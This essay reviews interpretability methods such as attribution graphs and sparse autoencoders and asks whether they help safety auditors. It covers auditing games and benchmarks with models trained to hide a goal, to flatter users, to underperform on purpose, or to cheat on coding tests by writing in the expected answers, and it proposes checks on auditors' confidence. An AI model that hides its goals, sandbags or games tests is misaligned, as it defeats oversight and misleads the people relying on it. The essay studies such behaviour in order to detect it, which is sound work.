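Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorized a similar sentence. Researchers can use an attribution graph to investigate which.

To build an attribution graph, researchers first replace part of the model with something easier to read. A language model has attention layers, which move information between words, and other layers that process the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the processing layers using features much like those of an SAE. They tested it on prompts that a small 18-layer model got right with less than 80% confidence, and their best substitute chose the same next word as the original on 50% of them.

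For each prompt, the researchers then add error nodes to make up for whatever the substitute gets wrong, and copy the original model's attention patterns. These changes guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model. As with Lakkaraju and Bastani's risk scores, matching outputs don't show that the two reach them in the same way.

Next, software calculates how much each active feature directly influences each later one:

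influence of s on t = strength of s × weight of the connection from s to t

In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the input of a "say Austin" feature. A "capital" feature with strength 3 and a weight of 1 adds 3. The total is 5, and "say Austin" becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. The sums are this simple only because the researchers hold attention fixed, so the graph doesn't show why the model moved information from one word to another.

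Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph to the nodes with the most influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues chose the cut-offs by hand and call them arbitrary. The table gives their results for one prompt about an acronym. Completeness, scored from 0 to 1, measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph.

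| Share of influence kept (approximate) | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The smallest graph is by far the easiest to read, and it omits the most.

The researchers then label the remaining features and merge similar ones into groups. Ameisen and colleagues did this mostly by hand, and they found human labels more reliable than automatic ones. Which features belong together depends on the prompt. For the acronym of a made-up organisation, they merged three features for the word "digital" because only its first letter mattered. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that would reduce this work.

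Features are easy to mislabel. For addition, the team could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled many features when they relied on example texts. For instance, they had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be worse for concepts like refusal, for which no such complete check exists.

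Finally, the researchers test the account by changing features in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that an intermediate step about the state affects the answer. Few of the explanation tools in earlier sections had such a direct test.

The test also depends on the researchers' choices, however. They usually change a whole group of features at once, and Ameisen and colleagues typically picked the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. The way the software applies the change also guarantees some agreement with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to effects on the model's output. They finalized their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which protects against adjusting the explanation to fit the results.

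Ameisen and colleagues also compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. The rank correlation was fairly high, at 0.72, but predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even for these, the team describes only a small fraction of what the model was doing. When they studied rhyming poems, for instance, they found features for a planned rhyme in about half the poems. In the others, the model may not have planned a rhyme, or the substitute model may have had no feature for the planned word.

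The researchers judged for themselves which explanations were satisfying, and people who felt they understood a loan model after seeing SHAP values were satisfied too. The Anthropic team has better grounds for satisfaction because it ran intervention tests. But it did not register hypotheses in advance or run a blinded comparison, so the figure of one quarter is not a measured rate of correct explanations.

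Ameisen and colleagues give examples of where the method fails.

- Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, the model picks option B. The graph traces the answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but not to how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that step depends on attention.
- For a disguised request to write malware, which the model refuses, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes. Nobody can trace where the refusal came from.
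- A model may invent an answer because a "can't answer" feature is silent when it should be active. Graphs show only active features unless a researcher already suspects a silent one and adds it.
- No single feature was active on all 12 prompts that the model completed with "during". Each covered only some of them, so a reader who finds a "say during" feature in one graph may not find it in the next.

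Researchers have since developed a way to add attention to the graphs, though many questions about it remain open.

These gaps matter most when a safety team looks for a problem and finds none. Lindsey and colleagues write that their methods could easily miss the important computation, and that a failed search would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe. Elsewhere they are more enthusiastic, reporting that trained users can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes. That makes the tool pleasant to use, but the plots that practitioners misjudged were also easy to read.

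### Features close to the cut-off

Another weakness concerns which features count as active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often an intervention changes the set of active features. The margin in the title is the distance between a feature's score and the cut-off for being active.

Li mostly studied SAEs that keep only the strongest few features at each word, such as 16 out of 32,768. Suppose an SAE keeps two features, and the three highest scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. A change earlier in the model raises the third score by 0.2, to 3.1. The third feature replaces the second, so the third feature's strength jumps from 0 to 3.1 and the second's falls from 3.0 to 0. A standard graph includes only the features that were active beforehand, so it predicts no change.

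Li zeroed one feature at a time in small language models and recorded what happened to the features at the next layer. Across five pairs of published SAEs, the set of active features changed in 74% to 89% of cases. Li scored each prediction by its relative error:

relative error = size of (predicted change − actual change) / size of actual change

The error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction of no change. On the main pair of SAEs, the median error was 0.739 for the standard graph and 0.121 for Li's alternative, which recalculates which features are active after the intervention.

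Smaller interventions caused far fewer problems. When Li reduced a feature's strength by a tenth, the active set changed in 19% to 25% of cases, and the standard graph's error on the main pair was only 0.017. But researchers often make large changes when they test graphs. Ameisen and colleagues usually reversed a feature's strength, which is a larger change than setting it to zero.

Li also trained SAEs of the same design from different random starting points and tried to rewrite one SAE's graph using another's features. By Li's measure, this recovered 85% of the original graph using all of the other SAE's features, but only 47% using just its active ones. Most of the loss involved features slightly below the cut-off. Two teams could therefore use the same method and get noticeably different graphs of the same model.

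The standard graph was more accurate than the alternative when Li used both to predict how an intervention would shift the model's preference between a correct and an incorrect verb form. Its average error was 0.146, compared with 0.285 for the alternative and 0.237 for predicting no change. A standard graph can evidently be poor at predicting which features switch on or off and still be of some use for predicting the output.

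The results may also not carry over to Anthropic's graphs. The standard graph had a low error (0.075) on a pair of SAEs that keep every feature with a positive score. Anthropic's transcoders instead give each feature its own threshold, and Li did not measure any SAEs of that kind.

### The auditing game

Checking a graph by intervening on the model shows whether one explanation of one output holds up. Auditing a model with a planted flaw is closer to a safety team's job, which is to find a problem that nobody has pointed out. The earlier tests with dog photographs and hidden triggers used the same idea.

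For an auditing game in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to have a hidden goal. The model was trained on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and it learned to write answers that those biases favor. For example, when asked for a poem, it usually added a rhyme about the poem, because the documents described this as something reward models score highly. The researchers also penalized it for mentioning the biases, so it didn't reveal its goal.

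*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four blinded human teams then found the goal. This shows that people can uncover a goal that a model conceals. But with only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and we can't separate the value of a tool from the skill of the team using it. *AuditBench* also mentions a 2025 game in which auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed, and access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough.

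Lindsey and colleagues later drew attribution graphs of the model with the hidden goal. A feature for reward-model biases was active in all 100 short chats they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat formatting. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. The graphs gave a convincing account of how the goal affected the model's answers. However, the researchers already knew the goal, so they did not test whether the graphs would have helped them discover it.

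### AuditBench

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and scepticism about laws to regulate AI. They taught each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models.

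The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It audited every model 16 times with each tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many raw texts for the model to continue, written by a second AI | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
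| Many prompts with the start of the model's answer already filled in | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Reports from an automated behaviour test | 30.9% |
| Steering of the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not look inside the model. They also needed the second AI to write a varied set of prompts. An agent that had to write its own prompts did no better with the tools than with chat alone.

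Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped mainly on easy targets. On models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

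Some individual behaviours were exceptions. In one set of audits, the agent detected the model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose labels pointed it towards AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with two of the prompting tools.

The agent also failed to use helpful evidence about a model that cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The SAE displayed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. As with the hidden triggers in image models, guessing an unknown flaw is much harder than recognising a known one.

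Steering towards honesty hurt the audits because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead of the real one. As in the bail study, the auditor received a plausible but false account of the model. This is not evidence that reading SAE features has the same effect.

Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting a behaviour through narrow training may leave unusually clear traces inside a model. If so, these tools could work even less well on flaws that arise naturally. The main results also all come from one base model and a fairly small AI agent, which may have used the tools badly.

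### Simpler methods as the control

A tool can appear to reveal a model's workings when asking the model would have worked as well. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed the *Pando* benchmark to rule this out. They trained 720 small models to use a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information. A rule might be to violate a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently cited a different rule.

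An AI reader saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one interpretability tool, and predicted the rest. When the models' own explanations were truthful, they helped at least as much as any tool. When they weren't, tools that measure how sensitive the decision is to each input improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuit tracing did not reliably help beyond the ten decisions alone.

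According to Zhong and colleagues, the results differed because the sensitivity measures tracked which pieces of information affected the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which pieces were present. For example, a feature labelled "logging" may be active whenever the prompt mentions logging, whether or not the model uses that information. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether circuit tracing helps auditors, but the models had only two billion parameters. The readers were also AI systems working from a single batch of output, whereas a person could have followed up a hunch with an intervention.

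Planted rules are also unlike most faults. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects odd behaviours that nobody planted. In one, Google's model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30, so the names had probably caused it.

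An AI predictor read the original exchange and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Access to SAE features did not improve its predictions, and neither did two newer tools that describe a model's activity in ordinary language. The researchers tried three families of predictor and had another AI optimize the prompts overnight, but the result was the same. The tools changed some of the predictor's answers, but cases in which their output was unhelpful or misleading offset the improvements.

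The output usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. For one tool, a causal statement appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The predictor had to infer causation from two concepts appearing near each other, and people reading a list of active features have to do the same.

Karvonen and colleagues did not test attribution graphs, which are meant to supply those causal links. The task they used is also a proxy, because anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see the result. They barred the predictor from intervening on the model for the same reason. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes getting clear gains for AI auditors from such tools as an open problem, although the evidence it cites appears to be this same experiment.

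Newer methods may do better. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that briefly retraining a small part of a model can bring out a hidden behaviour even when nobody knows what triggers it. The method has worked in controlled settings, but the paper does not compare it with other auditing methods.

### Clean models and confidence

AuditBench measures how often an auditor identifies a flaw that is certain to be there. The agent was instructed to find a planted behaviour and could not report that a model was sound. It was not penalised for its nine or more wrong guesses. If each of ten independent guesses had a 5% chance of being right, at least one would be right about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

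A safety team can't ignore the wrong guesses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal and an audit correctly flags 58% of them, or 29 models. If the audit also flags 5% of the other 950, it raises about 48 false alarms, and 38% of the flagged models have a hidden goal. If it flags half of the 950, fewer than 6% of the flagged models do. The detection rate is the same in both cases, and AuditBench doesn't estimate the false-alarm rate.

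*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) addresses this problem. The researchers planted three kinds of flaw in medical models trained on real patient data, which contain natural irregularities that an auditor could mistake for flaws. They fixed the rules for judging the auditor's reports before the first run, reasoning that an auditor that reports everything it sees is not useful.

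The experiment by Karvonen and colleagues also penalizes false positives, because the predictor judged edits that had little or no effect as well as edits that mattered. The predictor had to state a probability for each edit, but the researchers scored how often it was right and how well it ranked the edits, not whether its probabilities were accurate.

Even accurate probabilities from an AI predictor would not show that people judge their own certainty well. Of these audits, only the games used human auditors, and the published comparisons of tools since then have used AI agents. Those comparisons show that SAE features and circuit tracing often fail to make an auditor more accurate. None of these audits measured whether those tools make a human auditor more confident, as explanation charts did for the fraud reviewers.

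## What carries over to safety teams and how they can test it

No one has yet measured the confidence of human auditors directly, so the argument that safety teams overrate their tools has to rely on studies of other people.

1. Trained people who read explanation tools are often surer of what they have learned than their accuracy warrants.
2. Safety researchers read SAE features and attribution graphs under similar conditions.
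3. Their usual methods do not correct the resulting mistakes before a decision depends on them.
4. Therefore, some safety decisions rest on more confidence than the readings justify.

This argument is about people who are confident but wrong about what a tool shows. It doesn't depend on explanations making experts accept more wrong outputs, and there is little evidence that they do.

### Trained readers

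The evidence supports the premise that explanation tools often make trained readers overconfident, as long as "often" isn't read too strongly. Fraud reviewers became more confident with explanation charts but no more accurate, and about half the practitioners surveyed in 2020 misdescribed a plot's axis. But the data scientists at ING were fairly confident that they understood their plots and still didn't want to deploy the model.

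Experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The radiologists saw suggestions, not explanations, so the result bears only on how well expertise protects people. A safety researcher who has just checked ten accurate labels may be similarly unprepared for a wrong one.

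Experts may also think the problem affects only other people. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025), a paper on forensic mental health assessments, lists as a common fallacy the belief that bias affects only incompetent or unethical practitioners. It argues that self-awareness is not enough and that experts need structured, external procedures.

### Where safety researchers are better placed

Safety researchers often build the tools they use, so they are unlikely to misunderstand what an axis shows. But in the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, people who understood the tool more accurately made fewer errors of some kinds but were no more thorough. Researchers may also want the tools they built to work.

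Safety teams can intervene on the model, which the clinicians and most of the law students could not do. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent investigate odd behaviours by editing prompts and counting how often each behaviour recurred. Each investigation took 5 to 15 experiments and cost one or two dollars. Where teams can run such a test, they don't have to trust a reading of the model's internals.

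Safety teams also spend weeks on a model, so mistakes that practitioners made in four minutes are weak evidence about the mistakes these teams would make. But extra time helps only if people use it to try to prove themselves wrong. The AI agent that reworded one feature label 45 times, for example, learned nothing more about the feature.

### Where they are worse placed

Researchers most need these tools for questions they can't settle by intervening. Karvonen and colleagues point to the system cards (reports published with new models) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, where Anthropic used interpretability tools to investigate, for instance, whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. Nobody knows the right answer, so, they write, "it is hard to know how much to rely on the tool outputs". They add that most of the examples come with hedges. These suggest that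 the researchers were suitably cautious, but without an error rate, a reader can't tell how much to discount the result.

Without right answers to check against, researchers also get no feedback. Language models write most of the labels, and *Who Does What?* cites a finding that explanations lead people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers are. A three-word label is probably less persuasive than a paragraph of reasoning, but a researcher may read many labels.

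Practice on planted flaws could worsen overconfidence, because a team that does well on them may expect too much of the same tool on an ordinary model. According to Karvonen and colleagues, narrow training often leaves the model with an active concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can find a model's secret word by looking for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt itself, so no concept seems out of place.

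Finally, people have a reason to check alarming readings harder than reassuring ones, because an alarming reading may delay a release that a reassuring one may support. Nobody appears to have measured whether safety researchers do so.

Safety teams are therefore fairly comparable to other users on questions that have no independent test, but much less so on questions they actually test by intervening.

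### One source of evidence among several

A defender of interpretability can accept most of this and reply that no one should rely on a label alone. SAEs did poorly on known concepts, and those results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues accept the results but still call SAEs "powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts", including in auditing and safety. When researchers use SAEs for discovery, they can catch a bad label with another method.

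Karvonen and colleagues question how much the tools add even as a source of hypotheses. They took four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained badly translated examples. The researchers described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes, ten times per case. For both models in every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

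There were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes. Someone also has to find out which of the five guesses is right. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools may be more useful for scanning large numbers of transcripts or studying models with planted flaws.

Different methods catch different problems. In the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, reports from an automated behaviour test slightly lowered the agent's overall success. With those reports, the agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it detected a planted concern with animal welfare in 37 of 64, compared with 60 with chat alone.

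Several sources are better than one only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a team starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a model is safe, then gets two reassuring results, each twice as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If the results are independent, the odds become 16 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe is about 6%. But if the team chose its test prompts by reading the feature labels, the second result may add no new evidence. If it doesn't, the odds are only 8 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe is about 11%.

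### Making people think before they accept

The best-known remedy for overreliance is cognitive forcing, designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on 199 crowdworkers, who saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

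Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. The table shows which ingredient people chose to remove when the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's mistake | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |

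Forcing undid a little under half of the harm, and people would still have done far better on these meals with no AI. Across all meals, forcing made no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%). The three forcing designs did not differ clearly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

People also found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They rated them slightly lower on trust and preference, but those differences could be due to chance. People who liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so popularity may be a poor basis for choosing tools.

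People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others on the measure that required both the right ingredient and the best replacement, but the two groups gained about equally on the ingredient alone. Safety researchers probably enjoy such thinking more than most people. They may also tolerate the inconvenience. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, a researcher named Riva suggests that in high-stakes fields "professionals may be more willing to engage with friction-inducing mechanisms".

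Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list both forcing and second opinions among the methods that helped. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI advice introduced into judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made people defer to the machine more.

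Withholding part of an explanation is another way to make people think. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for shortest paths through a network and 210 corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Hiding information seems a poor choice when the full explanation lets people check the answer.

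In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Overreliance was lowest among people who had to identify the assumptions behind the plan and highest among those who had to imagine changing a step, although users considered the second exercise more helpful. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically clear. Neither group differed clearly from people who got no questions, so the paper's claim that questioning assumptions reduced overreliance is too strong.

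An adjusted analysis in the same paper ranks the groups' accuracy in the reverse order. It also reverses which tasks were harder, so a coding mistake is one possible explanation.

Deciding first may not stop an AI's output from influencing people's confidence, either. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reconsidered after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI over their first judgment. The paper calls this possible "passive reassurance". A safety team should therefore record people's confidence before and after they see a label, even if their answer stays the same.

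The wording of an output matters too. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports a 2022 experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians chose between medical and police help in mental health emergencies. Recommendations from a biased AI biased both groups' decisions, but descriptive flags from the same AI did not. A feature display could similarly show where a feature was active without stating that the model is being deceptive. It could also show how often feature labels are wrong, since warnings about AI error made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in three experiments by Vicente and Matute (*Warning people about the risk of AI error*).

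### Four checks a team could run

The most basic check is a no-tool control. Two groups investigate the same model for the same time, and both can chat with it and edit prompts, but only one has the tool. Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on what a tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision beyond the examples and explanations the reader already has. No reader can gain anything if I is zero, and even a perfect reader gains at most √0.01, or ten percentage points, if I is 0.02.

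In their own comparison, SAE features and circuit tracing did not reliably help AI readers. A team that finds no benefit should look at how people used the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues' agents sometimes used a tool too little, sometimes could not separate signal from noise, and sometimes failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis.

For a second check, the team swaps some labels between features without telling readers which ones. The swap resembles the rearranged plots shown to data scientists in 2020. Zhong and colleagues ran a similar test with models that cited a false rule. AI readers got 73.1% right with the false explanations and 75.0% without them. Those who saw the explanations also named the decoy inputs more often than chance would predict (21.8% against 15.2%). The harm was small, perhaps because the readers also had ten real decisions that could contradict the explanation.

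More capable readers are not necessarily less likely to be misled by a model's explanations. Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to explain their own behaviour, and the explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Teams should also mix clean models in with flawed ones, without telling auditors how many of each there are. Auditors would state the probability that each model has a flaw before learning the answer. Teams could then measure the false-alarm rate as well as the detection rate. But this test needs many models, and an auditor can't audit the same model twice.

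The last check is to write down predictions before an intervention. Karvonen and colleagues provide a good template, which lists the behaviour, its current frequency, the proposed edit, and the claim that the edit will change that frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Half of their claims were false, even though all came from experiments that had seemed worth running. For a feature intervention, a researcher might write that suppressing the "Texas" features will cut the answer "Austin" from 90% to below 60%, with 80% confidence. Writing the prediction down also stops people from changing their explanation to fit the result.

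Across all the settings tested on the main model, the three tools changed the predictor's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These teams have run controls without the tools and tests with false claims, but only with AI agents as readers. No team appears to have published the same checks on human safety researchers.

### An invented calibration test

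Suppose a researcher judges whether each of 40 feature labels is correct, where half are genuine and half are swapped. For each judgment, the researcher states the probability of being right, from 50% to 100%. The stated probabilities average 85%, but only 26 of the 40 judgments (65%) are right, so the researcher is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

| | Judged correct | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
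| 20 genuine labels | 18 | 2 |
| 20 swapped labels | 12 | 8 |

With only 40 items, the researcher's true accuracy could plausibly be between about 50% and 78%, so the overconfidence could be between 7 and 35 points. Someone guessing at random would get at least 26 right about 4% of the time. Measuring accuracy to within five points would take about 350 labels.

Whether the researcher is overconfident also depends on the share of swapped labels. If only one label in ten were wrong, and the researcher accepted good and bad labels at the same rates as before, accuracy would be 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%, which would exactly match the researcher's confidence. Readers should therefore know roughly how many labels are false, and the team should report the 12 accepted swaps (60%) separately, because that figure does not depend on the share of swapped labels.

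The genuine labels need checking as well. If six of the 20 were faulty, a perfect reader would reject them and score only 34 out of 40. A swapped label may also turn out to be accurate, since two features can fit the same description, and a perfect reader would then lose a point for accepting it. The team would have to test every label on a wide range of texts beforehand.

To test whether the tool caused the overconfidence, a second group would write and rate their own labels for the same features, seeing only the activating passages. If this group were also 20 points overconfident, the automatic labels would not be the cause. At the pace of the experts who sorted Gemma features by hand, 40 labels would take each person less than an hour.
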